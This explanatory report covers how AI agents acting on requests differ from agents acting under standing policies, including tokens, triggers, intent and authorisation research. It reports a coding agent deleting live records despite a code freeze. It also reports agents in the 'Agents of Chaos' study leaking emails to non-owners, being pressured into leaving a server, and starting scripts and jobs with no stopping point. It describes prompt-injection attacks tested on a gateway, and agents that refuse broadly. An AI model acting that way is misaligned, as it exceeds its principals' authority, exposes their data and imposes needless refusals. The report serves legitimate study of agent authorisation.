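# Who supplies the intent behind an AI system's actions, and how long its authority lasts

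## What is the difference between acting on a request and acting under a standing policy?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can act in other software, such as by reading mail, editing files, placing orders or moving money. Some agents start work when a person types a message and stop when they have dealt with it. Others start at a set hour, or when an email comes in, under instructions that somebody wrote days or months earlier. Payments made in these two ways look the same on a bank statement, but they differ in whose purpose the payment served, who permitted it, and whether that permission was still valid when the payment was made.

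A standing policy is an instruction, given in advance, for what a system should do whenever stated conditions are met. For example, the owner of a small firm might connect an AI assistant to the firm's mailbox, order records and bank. She can make a single request that names the whole action, such as "pay invoice 1041, €320". She can also name a goal and leave the steps to the assistant, as in "clear the March supplier invoices by Friday, at most €4,000". Or she can set a standing policy before going on holiday, such as "whenever an approved supplier's invoice under €500 matches an order, pay it, up to €3,000 a month".

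The owner is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts (strictly, the principal is the firm, and she speaks for it). While the assistant works through the March invoices, it is a delegated system, which pursues a goal a user has just given it and chooses the steps itself. When it pays a €180 bill in July because the bill matched an order, it is a standing-policy system, which acts without a new request when an event or time fits the policy. "Operational intent" has no standard definition, but here it means the purpose a particular action serves when the system carries it out, together with the person or body whose purpose it is. For invoice 1041, the intent is the owner's, and she formed it a minute ago. For the July bill, the intent is still hers, but she formed it earlier, about a class of invoices, and may never have seen this one.

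### Capability, authority and the access token

Capability is what a system is technically able to do, while authority is what it is permitted to do on a principal's behalf. The assistant's bank connection may well be able to send €9,000 to a stranger, but none of the owner's three instructions permits that. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu warn that without explicit built-in controls, the distinction disappears and systems act to the limits of what they can do. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a coding agent that ran a command on day nine of an eleven-day software build, wiping live records for about 1,200 executives and as many companies, despite a repeated instruction to freeze the code. The freeze was only written in the agent's instructions, and one credential gave access to both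 the test system and the real one.

A grant is the recorded act by which a principal gives authority, and its scope is the set of actions, resources, amounts and purposes it covers. A credential is what a system presents to obtain access. The most common kind for agents is the access token. In a simplified example, an account owner logs in to a bank and approves an assistant's connection. The bank then issues a token, a long string of characters, and ties it to a list of scopes, each naming a kind of operation, such as reading the balance or creating a payment. The assistant attaches the token to every request. The bank checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that one of its scopes covers the operation, and refuses the request if any check fails. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, lets outside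 programs start a user's stored tasks with a bearer token, and limits each token's scope to starting one particular task.

Few tokens match the grant behind them that closely. A scope called "create payments" can't include the condition "only if the invoice matches an order". Bucci and Lu see a persistent difficulty in the fact that a system can stay within its technical authorisation and still depart from what the principal meant. The token may keep the assistant out of the payroll, but something else has to enforce the €500 limit.

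### A trigger is not a permission

A trigger is the event, time or condition that starts an action. Under the owner's standing policy, the trigger is the arrival of an invoice. The supplier controls that trigger, and so does anyone able to forge the supplier's letterhead. Permission to pay therefore has to come from the policy, with the invoice serving only as an occasion to use it. If an invoice's arrival counted as permission, anyone who sent one could authorise a payment from the firm.

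According to *Standing orders*, part of the documentation for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, the user writes down in a text file what the agent may do, and separate timers determine when it does it. In the sample order for finance work, a new data file starts the processing but doesn't expand what the agent may do. The agent immediately alerts the owner to any single item above $500, and its recommendations need the owner's approval.

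Anthropic has Claude carry out a stored prompt as its assignment when a trigger fires, but the prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during the run, because the trigger shows only that an authorised session saved the text earlier. Any text that an outside program sends with its call, such as the body of an error alert, is labelled as untrusted data. Claude is to follow instructions in that text only if the stored prompt instructs it to.

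Other products make this distinction harder to see. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a recurring instruction for the Hermes agent, stored as text that enters an idle conversation as a normal user turn. If a model treats a user turn as consent, it can't tell from the message's role that the user is asleep. This may be harmless most nights, since the instruction is the user's own, but if she wrote it last week, it can't be her answer to a question that came up this evening.

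### Autonomy is a separate matter

A standing policy does not always involve more autonomy than a request. When the owner asks the invoice assistant to clear the March invoices, it may search the mailbox, discover that two suppliers billed twice, write to another about a missing order number, and decide whom to pay first under the €4,000 ceiling. That single request could lead to several hundred steps before she looks again. Under the standing policy, the assistant may do only what ordinary accounting software could do, comparing two figures and making one payment, even though nobody asked for that payment.

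Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, supplies the missing distinction, between executing a fixed policy and generating a course of action from a goal. His example of fixed execution is the Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of servers in the state its engineers specified. It acts unprompted, day and night, and its developer settled every response beforehand. An AI agent with a goal in plain language composes steps that did not exist until it had the goal. Foster treats this as a continuum, running from fixed procedures through planners to open-ended generation. (By "policy" he means any mapping from situations to actions, which is wider than an instruction from a principal.)

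His continuum measures how much of the behaviour is determined at run time. It doesn't cover who asked or when, so a system at any point on it can be acting on a request or under a standing policy. Harrison Chase, who heads the agent-software company LangChain, makes a similar distinction in a recorded talk, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*. He argues that agents that respond to background events need not be fully autonomous, and that "deep research" tools, which work for a long time on one question, aren't exactly agents of that sort.

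Requests and standing policies can lead an assistant to do things its owner wouldn't want in different ways. When the owner requests a goal, she leaves the means open, so the assistant may take a step she would have refused had she been watching. Under a standing policy, the assistant may act on an occasion when she would no longer approve. For example, she might have approved a payment to a supplier in January but want to stop the same payment in July because the two are in a dispute. If the policy's conditions still match, the assistant could pay anyway.

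One system can face both risks at once. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives this example instruction: every night at 2am, take the top bug from the issue tracker, attempt a fix, and open a draft of the change. The clock starts each run under a standing policy, and the agent then chooses its own steps toward the goal. The owner's equivalent would be "on the last working day of each month, clear that month's supplier invoices, at most €4,000".

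An instruction can also change from one kind to the other. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to run a task in an ordinary chat first, refine the result, and then tell ChatGPT when to run it again, which turns the request into a scheduled task. The wording may hardly change, but the user no longer needs to be present for the next run. In Claude Code, a user can also start a stored task by hand with a "Run now" button. So "delegated" and "standing-policy" describe how a system came to take a particular action, and are poor labels for whole products.

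### The forms in use in 2026

Scheduled tasks are the simplest form of standing policy. In Claude Code, a user saves a prompt with the code repositories and outside services it needs, and Anthropic's servers run it at most once an hour, even when the user's laptop is closed. Anything the task does through the user's accounts appears under the user's name. Anthropic includes every service the user has connected unless the user removes it, and the agent can both read from and write to those services, so many tasks start with more access than their prompts require. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, free users can have a task run once a day and eligible paying users once an hour.

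A second form, now often called an ambient agent, responds to events. Chase (2025) introduced the name in *Introducing ambient agents*, writing that these agents "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly", potentially on several events at a time. He expects people to stay involved. For example, an email agent may notify its user of a document that needs a signature, ask whether she wants to attend a conference, or draft a reply for her to review. ChatGPT's version responds to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. Before relying on it, the user reviews a trigger, a condition and a prompt, which are much the same parts as in the owner's invoice policy. OpenAI caps these runs at 30 an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's event-triggered tasks. An action that sends a message or changes outside data may need approval, in which case the task pauses until the user gives it.

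In one of Claude Code's permission modes, whether it needs permission depends on who can start a run. It can publish a new private page without asking if the run starts on a schedule or by the user's own click, but it must ask first if an outside program or a GitHub event starts the run.

Agents that wake at intervals act under the loosest kind of standing policy. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes a "heartbeat" that gives the agent a turn in its main conversation every 30 minutes by default, to bring up anything that needs attention. OpenClaw's documentation for an earlier version gives a default prompt with instructions to read a checklist file, follow it strictly, and not infer old tasks from past chats. If the user hadn't written that file, the run still went ahead and the model decided what to do.

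### How much idle-time activity comes from users' schedules

In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) tried to measure how far AI systems direct themselves. The scale rates seven dimensions, including memory and goal formation, from 0 (inert) to 5 (sets its own goals). Each dimension gets an Active score for behaviour during a user's task and an Ambient score for idle periods. Idle work that only follows a schedule scores 2, and a response to an outside event that adapts to context scores 3. To score 4, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, which requires some activity to continue when every prompt, schedule and event is removed.

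Three task agents, Claude Code, Manus and Hermes, averaged between 2.29 and 2.43 on the Active side and between 0.57 and 1.86 on the Ambient side. Presgraves attributes their Ambient scores entirely to schedules that users had configured. None of the agents' idle behaviour passed the test. Of the six systems he scored, only Airi, a companion program, passed, with an Ambient average of 3.86.

Presgraves built Airi and was the only rater. He scored the other five systems mainly from public documentation, so for them the Idle-Gap Test was closer to an argument than an experiment. Airi's result depends on treating its internal timer as only a supply of computing time. Presgraves concedes that a rater who saw the timer as a schedule would cap the affected scores at 2.

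The finding about the task agents is more believable because it fits how their makers describe them, but "that users had configured" overstates the users' role. Hermes has a high Ambient score because of a nightly self-improvement cycle, which sounds more like a product feature than something a user asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may create a weekly finance update the user never set up. OpenClaw calls its heartbeat "system-owned". In such cases the vendor wrote the standing policy and the user, at most, left it switched on. OpenClaw has also moved in the other direction. Version 2026.8.1 removed a feature that extracted follow-up tasks from conversations, and users who want reminders must now create them explicitly. The evidence supports the claim that idle activity in these task agents comes from rules set beforehand, but it is weaker on who set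 them.

Passing the test would not confer any right to act, either. The test concerns what causes the activity, and according to Bucci and Lu, no automated system generates its own authority.

### The goal and the policy over time

Authority can lapse, meaning it ends without anyone withdrawing it, either by its own terms or because circumstances change. For example, if Friday passes with two March invoices unpaid, the authority to pay them lapses by its own terms. If the owner calls a halt on Wednesday, that is revocation, the deliberate withdrawal of authority before it would have lapsed. Her standing policy has no deadline. It also needs persistent state, meaning anything that outlives an interaction and can affect later actions, because the assistant has to keep a running total of payments to stay within €3,000 a month. OpenClaw's *How automations work* describes a database that keeps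 job definitions and run history through restarts. According to OpenClaw, an automation's connected tools keep only the authority they had when the user created or reauthorised the job, and the software checks that authority against current policy at each run.

| | The goal: "clear the March supplier invoices by Friday, at most €4,000" | The policy: "whenever an approved supplier's invoice under €500 matches an order, pay it, up to €3,000 a month" |
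|---|---|---|
| Who authorises? | The owner, just now, for one piece of work; the assistant picks the steps | The owner, earlier, for a class of payments; each invoice supplies only the occasion |
| For how long? | Until the invoices are paid, the €4,000 is spent or Friday passes | No end date; the monthly cap renews, and the policy runs until she withdraws it or circumstances end it |
| What survives? | The payment records, and perhaps a bank token that nobody cancelled | The policy, its trigger, the running total and the credential for the next payment |

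## Whose intent is carried out when nobody has just asked?

When the assistant paid the €180 bill in July, the owner was on holiday. The supplier had sent the invoice, a software company had chosen the assistant's default settings, and a language model had matched the invoice to an order. All of them contributed to the payment. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the bearer of an intent, the person who has it, from the executor, which acts on it. People who act for themselves are both, but when an AI system acts for someone, that person is the bearer and the system is the executor. The paper defines an intent as the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the system is to bring about. For any particular action, we can therefore ask whose condition the system was working to meet.

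### Six candidates

Someone who has just made a request is the easiest candidate, because she names the result and can tell at once whether she got it. For invoice 1041, the owner is therefore by far the strongest candidate. The July bill, however, has no current requester. Even when there is a requester, an action can carry out that person's intent without being authorised, because asking for something doesn't entitle a person to it. If a stranger emails the assistant for a list of the firm's suppliers and the assistant sends it, the operational intent is the stranger's because the disclosure serves the stranger's purpose, but the owner never authorised it.

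Whoever writes a standing policy sets its purpose, condition and limits. In July, the assistant checks the invoice against the owner's wording and stays within her €500 limit. If it paid the wrong supplier, it would fail by her standard. The July payment therefore most plausibly carries out her intent, although it is harder to say how far that intent extends to cases she never thought of.

Suppose the firm's bookkeeper had typed the policy instead. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal from the delegator, who assigns the task, and from the party that keeps the agent running and can shut it down. Here the bookkeeper is the delegator and the firm is the principal, so the policy still serves the firm's purpose after she leaves. An organisation can also run an agent without being its principal, as when a vendor operates one for a customer who holds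 the mandate, Dias Ferreira's term for a recorded authorisation that the principal can revoke. The vendor could stop the payments, but they aren't made for the vendor's purposes.

Developers supply whatever the user leaves unset. Ram and colleagues point out that a system can shape an intent without taking any initiative, by silently filling in a default. Often the default only settles a detail, such as whether to pay on receipt or on the due date. Sometimes it also supplies the purpose, as with ChatGPT's unrequested weekly finance update. Dias Ferreira argues that a setting that only adjusts a service the product already provides isn't a mandate, because the behaviour comes from the designer's objectives. By that test, the first finance update carries out OpenAI's intent. That intent becomes the user's if she deliberately adopts the update as her own task, but leaving it switched on is weak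 evidence that she has.

Developers can use the same mechanism for quite different purposes. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects for personal agents, some built as assistants and others as companions. Both kinds used timers to wake the model while the user was away. The assistants used that time to continue tasks, while the companions more often used it to write about the agent's own day, and gave the relationship itself as the reason for messaging the user. Feng and colleagues didn't run the software, so they can show what the developers configured but not how the agents behaved.

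The sender of a triggering event contributes the occasion and some facts. The supplier also gets what it wants, but the assistant was following the owner's conditions and would have paid nothing if no order had matched. Satisfying someone's desire therefore isn't enough to make the intent theirs. Dias Ferreira applies this to a phishing message that demands an urgent transfer. The sender has no authority over the agent, so the agent should treat the demand as evidence of a likely scam, even if it reads like a command. If the agent obeys anyway, the transfer carries out the sender's intent, just as leaking the supplier list carried out the stranger's.

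That leaves the system itself, which selects the action. When it decides what order to clear the March invoices in, it is choosing a means to the owner's end. OpenClaw's old heartbeat is a harder case, because without a checklist the model had to decide what deserved attention. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. They understood the timers they had set up, but still felt that the agent, once they had caused it to wake, chose what to do. Nine of the ten described their agents as romantic partners, so their feelings may not be typical, but they describe the division of labour accurately. If the owner's only instruction is to see to whatever needs attention, her intent covers little more than looking for it. The particular purpose comes from the model's selection, and no person had it in mind. One can call that purpose system-authored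 without supposing that the model wants anything.

### Commanded, triggered and proactive behaviour

Dias Ferreira classifies behaviour by how it starts. Behaviour is commanded if it serves an instruction that meets three requirements: the source has authority over the agent and has proved its identity, the content directs the agent to act, and the instruction calls for action now. A standing rule does not meet the last requirement, so in his words it "authorizes but does not command".

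Behaviour is triggered if a fixed condition produces it directly. His example is a thermostat, which switches on the heating without anyone commanding it at that moment. Whoever set the temperature had already settled whether, when and how it would act, and the thermostat makes no judgement of its own.

Proactive behaviour also occurs without a current instruction, but here the system judges that the situation calls for a decision. Each standing commitment that the situation brings up gets a readiness score, λ, which must exceed a threshold, ϑ. The threshold rises when an action is risky, sensitive or likely to interrupt someone, and falls in an emergency. Dias Ferreira notes that an attacker could lower the threshold by faking urgency. Governed proactive behaviour must also stay within the actions that policy permits. An agent that starts an action outside those limits is still proactive,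 but it has broken a constraint.

He illustrates this with an always-present assistant that hears a colleague ask its principal to send a revised report by Friday, and hears the principal agree. Nobody has instructed the assistant, but the exchange bears on its standing commitment to look after the principal's obligations. It notes the deadline, finds that Friday is full, reserves time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It doesn't send anything, because policy forbids outgoing messages without confirmation, and it waits for a break in the conversation before mentioning what it has done.

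Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, start from the task specification, meaning whatever the current request or a preset rule already asks for. An intervention is proactive if it meets four conditions:

- The system introduces something the specification doesn't entail, such as a new subgoal or a time to act.
- It could have stayed silent, simply completed the specified task or done something else.
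- It chooses on the basis of beliefs about the user's objective, the surroundings and the consequences.
- Its aims include a benefit that the user endorses or that the parties share.

A timer set by the user does not meet the first condition, even if it makes the system speak first, because the rule has already fixed the trigger. Dias Ferreira reaches the same conclusion about a timer that produces a fixed action, but a different one about a timer that only wakes the system to consider whether anything needs doing.

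| Case | Dias Ferreira | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The user's timer sends a fixed reminder | Triggered | Preset automation, not proactive |
| A timer wakes the model, which decides whether to act | Proactive, if readiness passes the threshold | Proactive, if the model adds something the rule doesn't entail and could have stayed silent |
| The agent weighs up a vague request and asks a question before starting | Commanded, if the question serves the request | Can be proactive |

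Tang and colleagues disagree with Dias Ferreira mainly about how much an earlier instruction counts. Tang and colleagues put preset rules and current requests into one specification, so they don't count carrying out either as proactive. Dias Ferreira treats only current instructions as commands, and he counts behaviour that later arises to serve a standing commitment as proactive. His paper presents a theory without experiments and leaves open how well a language model could compute a readiness score.

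Neither definition determines whose intent an action carries out. The draft report is proactive under both, yet it serves a purpose the principal took on when he agreed to the Friday deadline. Taking the initiative doesn't give a system permission either. Tang and colleagues keep a separate ledger of permissions that only verified consent, a verified change of scope or a revocation can alter. The system's guess that the user would be willing never enters the ledger.

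### Who shaped the intent, and when it ends

Ram and colleagues built their taxonomy from 198 papers on interactive AI systems. Two of its six facets apply to standing policies. The first, provenance, is who determines the intent as the system understands it. An intent is user-authored if the owner alone determines it, system-authored if the software does, and co-authored if both do, as when the assistant proposes three payment rules and the owner edits one. The second, temporal scope, is how the system carries the intent forward. A momentary intent influences only the current turn, a decaying one gradually loses influence, and a persistent one keeps its full force until someone revises or revokes it. The intent behind the July payment is user-authored and persistent.

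They found that systems seldom trace which parts of a co-authored intent came from each side, and almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. This could matter a good deal for a system that acts later. If the owner once remarked that she likes to pay a certain supplier early, the assistant might store that remark as if it were as binding as her €500 limit.

Temporal scope describes how the system handles an intent, and the system may keep acting on it after the owner no longer holds the intention. In Cohen and Levesque's formal account, which became influential in AI, an intention is a goal that an agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved, unachievable or no longer relevant. The intention to clear the March invoices can end in any of these ways. A policy of paying whatever matches is never finally achieved, so the intention behind it ends only if the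 owner comes to believe that the policy can't work or no longer matters.

The account assumes that the agent with the goal is also the one whose beliefs change. With a standing policy, they are different parties. If the owner gets into a dispute with a supplier, she may no longer intend to pay that supplier, while the system still has its copy of her earlier intention.

### Does the author of a rule intend every case under it?

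A conditional intention is a commitment to do something if a condition holds, such as taking the bus if it rains. According to Ram and colleagues, the philosopher of action Bratman went further and treated personal policies as intentions meant to govern recurring situations indefinitely. This supports the view that the owner intended each payment. She decided when she wrote the policy, which would be pointless if she had to decide again about every invoice. She did not need to picture each payment, just as someone who orders milk for every weekday intends Thursday's delivery without having thought about Thursday.

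The argument doesn't prove that the owner intended the assistant to pay this particular invoice. She intended it to pay invoices of a certain kind, and she might not have recognised this one as the kind she meant. For example, a supplier might split a €900 delivery into two orders and bill €450 for each, so that both invoices match the wording of her instruction. Or a company she refuses to deal with might have taken over an approved supplier along with its name.

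Ram and colleagues' taxonomy also classifies the gap between what a user has specified and what the system must decide, which helps to separate such cases. A detail is underconstrained if any reasonable choice will do, such as which of the firm's two accounts to pay from. It is underexpressed if the user has an answer but never conveyed it. For example, the owner may have taken for granted that a split delivery counts as one purchase. A detail is indeterminate if the user cares about it but will form a view only when she faces the choice. The sale of the supplier may be like that. The owner's intent covers payment from either account and excludes the split invoices, but she doesn't yet have an intent about the supplier's new owner for the assistant to carry out.

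She therefore intends only the cases that fit the rule as she meant it, which may be fewer than the cases that fit its wording. The policy might still authorise a payment she didn't intend, because she wrote it. The assistant would then have permission to make that payment, but nobody would have a considered purpose for it.

How often this happens depends on how much the rule leaves to interpretation. A price limit and a matching order leave little, but Dias Ferreira's example, "take care of my travel", leaves a lot. The system has to turn it into standing goals to monitor and book trips, a spending cap, a ban on unconfirmed bookings and a preference for punctuality, and the traveller may not have had precisely any of these in mind.

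### A new instruction against an old policy

If the owner writes "don't pay Weber until I'm back", she contradicts her own policy for one supplier. Both instructions are hers, but the newer one reflects what she wants now, so it should prevail. "Pay Weber's €700 invoice today", however, exceeds her €500 limit. In Dias Ferreira's theory, an instruction can't widen the mandate, however clear it is. The principal has to amend the mandate through the same act of authorisation that created it. This is inconvenient for an owner who wants one bill paid, but it offers some protection if someone else is using her phone. If a request conflicts with a longer-term interest in the mandate, the agent can ask her about it.

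Developers mostly handle conflicts by training a model to rank instructions by source, an approach called an instruction hierarchy. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the original form, in which the developer's instructions override those of users and outside tools. Ranking by source doesn't clearly settle conflicts between instructions from the same person. In an example from *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026), a user asks for summaries of her unread emails without senders' names, for privacy, and later gives a conflicting instruction. Both instructions have the same rank. If the software had stored the earlier one among the developer's instructions, that location alone would make it outrank the later one.

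Models don't resolve such conflicts consistently. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models scenarios with mutually exclusive instructions, varied only how the instructions arrived, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. Models followed the first of two conflicting lines between 72% and 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they came in separate messages. When a policy at the start, in the system message, conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model tested usually followed the later lines, while OpenAI's gpt-oss usually followed the policy when it acted. An owner who changes the model behind her assistant could therefore change which of her own instructions it follows, without editing any of them. The study didn't test closed commercial models, so it can't show how those would behave.

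Finer rankings may help, but models have trouble applying them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed hierarchy of fewer than five levels is too coarse for agents that take instructions from many sources. Its benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, the results show that the problem remains unsolved. A model can miss a relevant instruction, choose the wrong set of instructions to follow, or choose the right set and still fail to follow it.

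### Several principals

The firm might have two directors who both instruct the assistant. If one forbids payments to new suppliers and the other forbids any payment over €300, under Dias Ferreira's rule the assistant may make only payments that both allow. This works for strict limits and gives each director a veto, but it doesn't work for preferences. If one director likes to pay early for the discount and the other likes to hold on to cash, the assistant can't satisfy both, and Dias Ferreira rules out silently averaging them. Someone must already have set an explicit rule about who decides.

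That rule can't come from better engineering alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties that may have a claim on an agent's behaviour, and treats how to rank their interests as a governance choice. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research, reports formal proposals that borrow from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. The review still lists conflicts among several principals as future work.

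The other party to a deal isn't a principal, though it may talk to the agent as much as the principal does. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, studied agents that get a briefing from a principal in one channel and deal with a counterparty in another. Some agents refused the counterparty's adversarial probes and still followed the principal's legitimate requests. Others refused broadly, which protects the principal's secrets but makes the agent less useful to her.

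### Owners, strangers and timers in a live test

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. The agents had email, a chat server, lasting memory and wide control of their own machines. Each had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner.

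The agents carried out most non-owner requests that didn't look harmful, even when they did nothing for the owner. After a non-owner pleaded urgency, an agent called Ash gave him a file listing 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine. Another researcher, angry that Ash had published his name, pressed it into agreeing to leave the server. Ash's owner had authority over it throughout, but this had no effect until he stepped in more than an hour later, when Ash agreed at once to stay.

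Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of a stakeholder model, a coherent representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes others. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. The company supplying a model could also intervene. An agent running on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" on politically sensitive topics, which served neither its owner's purpose nor the requester's.

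One failure in these case studies is enough to show that such a failure is possible. The studies don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use, and the researchers were looking for failures in early software with few restrictions.

People started most of the agents' actions. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run, so most acts that looked autonomous still involved someone who noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. Once, two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took one of them down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. Broken timers partly explain why people were so involved, and products with reliable schedules may need less human help. But even after an upgrade fixed some of the faults, Shapira and colleagues did not see the agents use heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue goals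 without explicit instructions.

The agents turned requests into ongoing activity. When a non-owner asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch for it going stale, Ash started two scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When he told Ash and a second agent to respond to each other's messages, they did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The second agent also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. All of this ran on the owners' machines, for a purpose set by someone with no authority over either agent.

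## How is authority limited when a user hands over a goal?

A user who tells an assistant to "clear the March supplier invoices by Friday, at most €4,000" specifies a set of invoices, a deadline and a spending limit. The assistant has to infer the rest. "March" could mean invoices dated in March or invoices due in March, and the limit may or may not include bank fees. "Clear" probably means "pay", but it could also cover querying a bill that looks wrong.

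The owner's request implies permission to search the mailbox, open attachments and look up orders, because the assistant can't do the job without those steps. It doesn't imply permission to change a supplier's bank details, because the assistant can pay the invoices without doing so, and fraudsters often ask for that change. Writing to a supplier about a missing order number is a borderline case. The assistant may be unable to match an invoice without the number, but it would be speaking for the firm to an outsider.

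Software can enforce a goal only after someone or something has turned it into a record. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) divides this process into stages. Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it, and inferred intent is the software's interpretation of it. Authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that the firm's existing permissions allow. The final stage is a short-lived certificate, a server record of what the assistant may do for this request. A mistake in the interpretation can carry through to the certificate.

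### What standard tokens can express

OAuth is the family of standards behind most access tokens. One OAuth standard, RFC 8693, lets a program exchange one token for another. Suppose the assistant needs to send the bank a request on the owner's behalf. It sends the authorisation server, which issues tokens, one token that represents her and another that represents itself. The server checks both and issues a new token, with the owner as its subject and the assistant in a field called "act", for "actor". The bank can then see who is acting and for whom. If the assistant hands the payments to a second agent, another exchange can nest the assistant's entry inside the new actor's, so the token records the whole chain. A related field, "may_act", restricts who may act for whom.

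RFC 9396, on Rich Authorization Requests, replaces a broad scope such as "create payments" with a structured description of an action on a resource. For invoice 1041, the request could specify a payment of €320 to the supplier's account. The owner approves those details, and the bank can refuse a payment that differs from them.

Recording a chain of actors doesn't limit what they can do. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, notes that neither standard provides a way for infrastructure to narrow the scope at each handover, to ban combinations of permitted actions, or to make permissions depend on what the agent has already done. The March goal needs the last of these, because a €600 payment is fine if the assistant has spent €3,000 but too much if it has spent €3,800. RFC 9396 lets each service define its own types, so a bank could define a payment type with a shared ceiling. But the bank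 would have to build the running total itself, and it still couldn't tell a March supplier invoice from any other bill.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that OAuth scopes don't match what users ask for. Scopes cover operators, such as "transfer", while users ask for operations, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". Rich Authorization Requests can include the amount and the payee, but only if both are known in advance. No scope can hold "a quarter of my Citi balance" before the agent has looked up the balance. If the user has to approve every payment once its amount is known, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues expect her to tire of it and switch on automatic approval.

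RFC 9396 can do more for the invoices than this criticism suggests. The assistant could collect the March bills first and then ask for one token that lists seven payments. But it would have to do much of the job before asking for the token, and the standard doesn't cover how it turns the owner's sentence into the list.

### Declared intent as a second limit

Muruaga's approach is to have whoever starts a session declare its purpose in a form that software can check. The declaration, called an intent specification, contains:

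- a statement of the objective;
- patterns for the resources the agent may use;
- the types of action it may take;
- resources it must never touch, whatever the other entries permit;
- optionally, a map of which actions may apply to which resources.

A gateway outside the model holds the specification and checks every action against it. The model doesn't infer the specification and can't edit it.

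The central result is that declared intent can narrow a grant but can't widen it. The agent already has a scope *S*, with resources *R* and action types *A*. The intent Ψ has its own lists, *R*<sub>Ψ</sub> and *A*<sub>Ψ</sub>. If *R*<sub>Ψ</sub> lies inside *R* and *A*<sub>Ψ</sub> lies inside *A*, then *S* permits every action that Ψ permits.

The proof shows that the scope permits every action the intent permits. If the intent permits an action, the action's resource is on the intent's list. The gateway checked at the start of the session that everything on that list is also on the scope's list, so the scope covers the resource too. The same reasoning applies to the type of action. The reverse isn't always true, because the scope may contain resources and action types that the intent leaves out.

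Suppose the firm lets the assistant read and pay any supplier invoice, and the gateway treats each invoice as a resource. For this session, the owner declares the actions "read" and "pay" and the resource pattern "March invoices". The assistant tries to pay Weber's March invoice for €410. The action and the invoice both match her declaration, and are therefore within the firm's scope, so the payment goes through. The assistant then tries to pay Weber's April invoice for the same amount. The gateway refuses because the invoice doesn't match her pattern, even though the firm's scope would permit the payment. The assistant has no access to payroll, so if she had declared "payroll" as a resource, the gateway would have rejected the declaration itself.

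A payment of €9,000 against Weber's March invoice would pass the same test, because Muruaga's model checks kinds of action and resource and leaves amounts to other software. It can, however, cap the number of irreversible actions in a session. Only the gateway's strict mode refuses actions outside the declared intent. The two milder modes allow them and log or flag them.

There is also an exception to "only narrow". The firm can forbid pairs of actions that are harmless separately, such as reading confidential files and sending messages outside the firm, but a declared intent that explicitly authorises both actions lifts the ban for that session. The result therefore holds for single actions and resources but not for combinations. Whoever starts the session has to fix such exceptions beforehand, so the model can't add them later.

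Muruaga tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted malicious instructions. He assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one. Checking actions against the declared intent cut successful destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and successful manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same kind of action as the user's own task. For example, if the user has asked to change a standing order, an attacker's different change to a standing order also appears to match the declared intent.

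These limits also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve high-impact actions. In banking, strict enforcement reduced the share from 68.8% to 50.0%. All the benchmarks were synthetic, so the reduction at a real firm could be quite different.

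### Deriving the limits from the request

Muruaga's method requires someone to write the lists. Sharma and colleagues try to derive the limits from the user's sentence instead, using a system called PAuth. Under PAuth, a user who submits a concrete task implicitly authorises only the operations needed to carry it out faithfully. The researchers compare this to an escrow company in a house sale. The buyer signs one contract, and the company may take each step the contract calls for, but it can't wire more of the buyer's money a month later.

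In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi card balance from her Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. PAuth works as follows:

1. The user signs the text, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. Each bank uses a language model to translate the task into a short program in a restricted language.
3. Ordinary software extracts from the program a description of the call that bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this a natural-language slice. Chase's slice describes a payment to the card of a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports, provided it exceeds $1,000.
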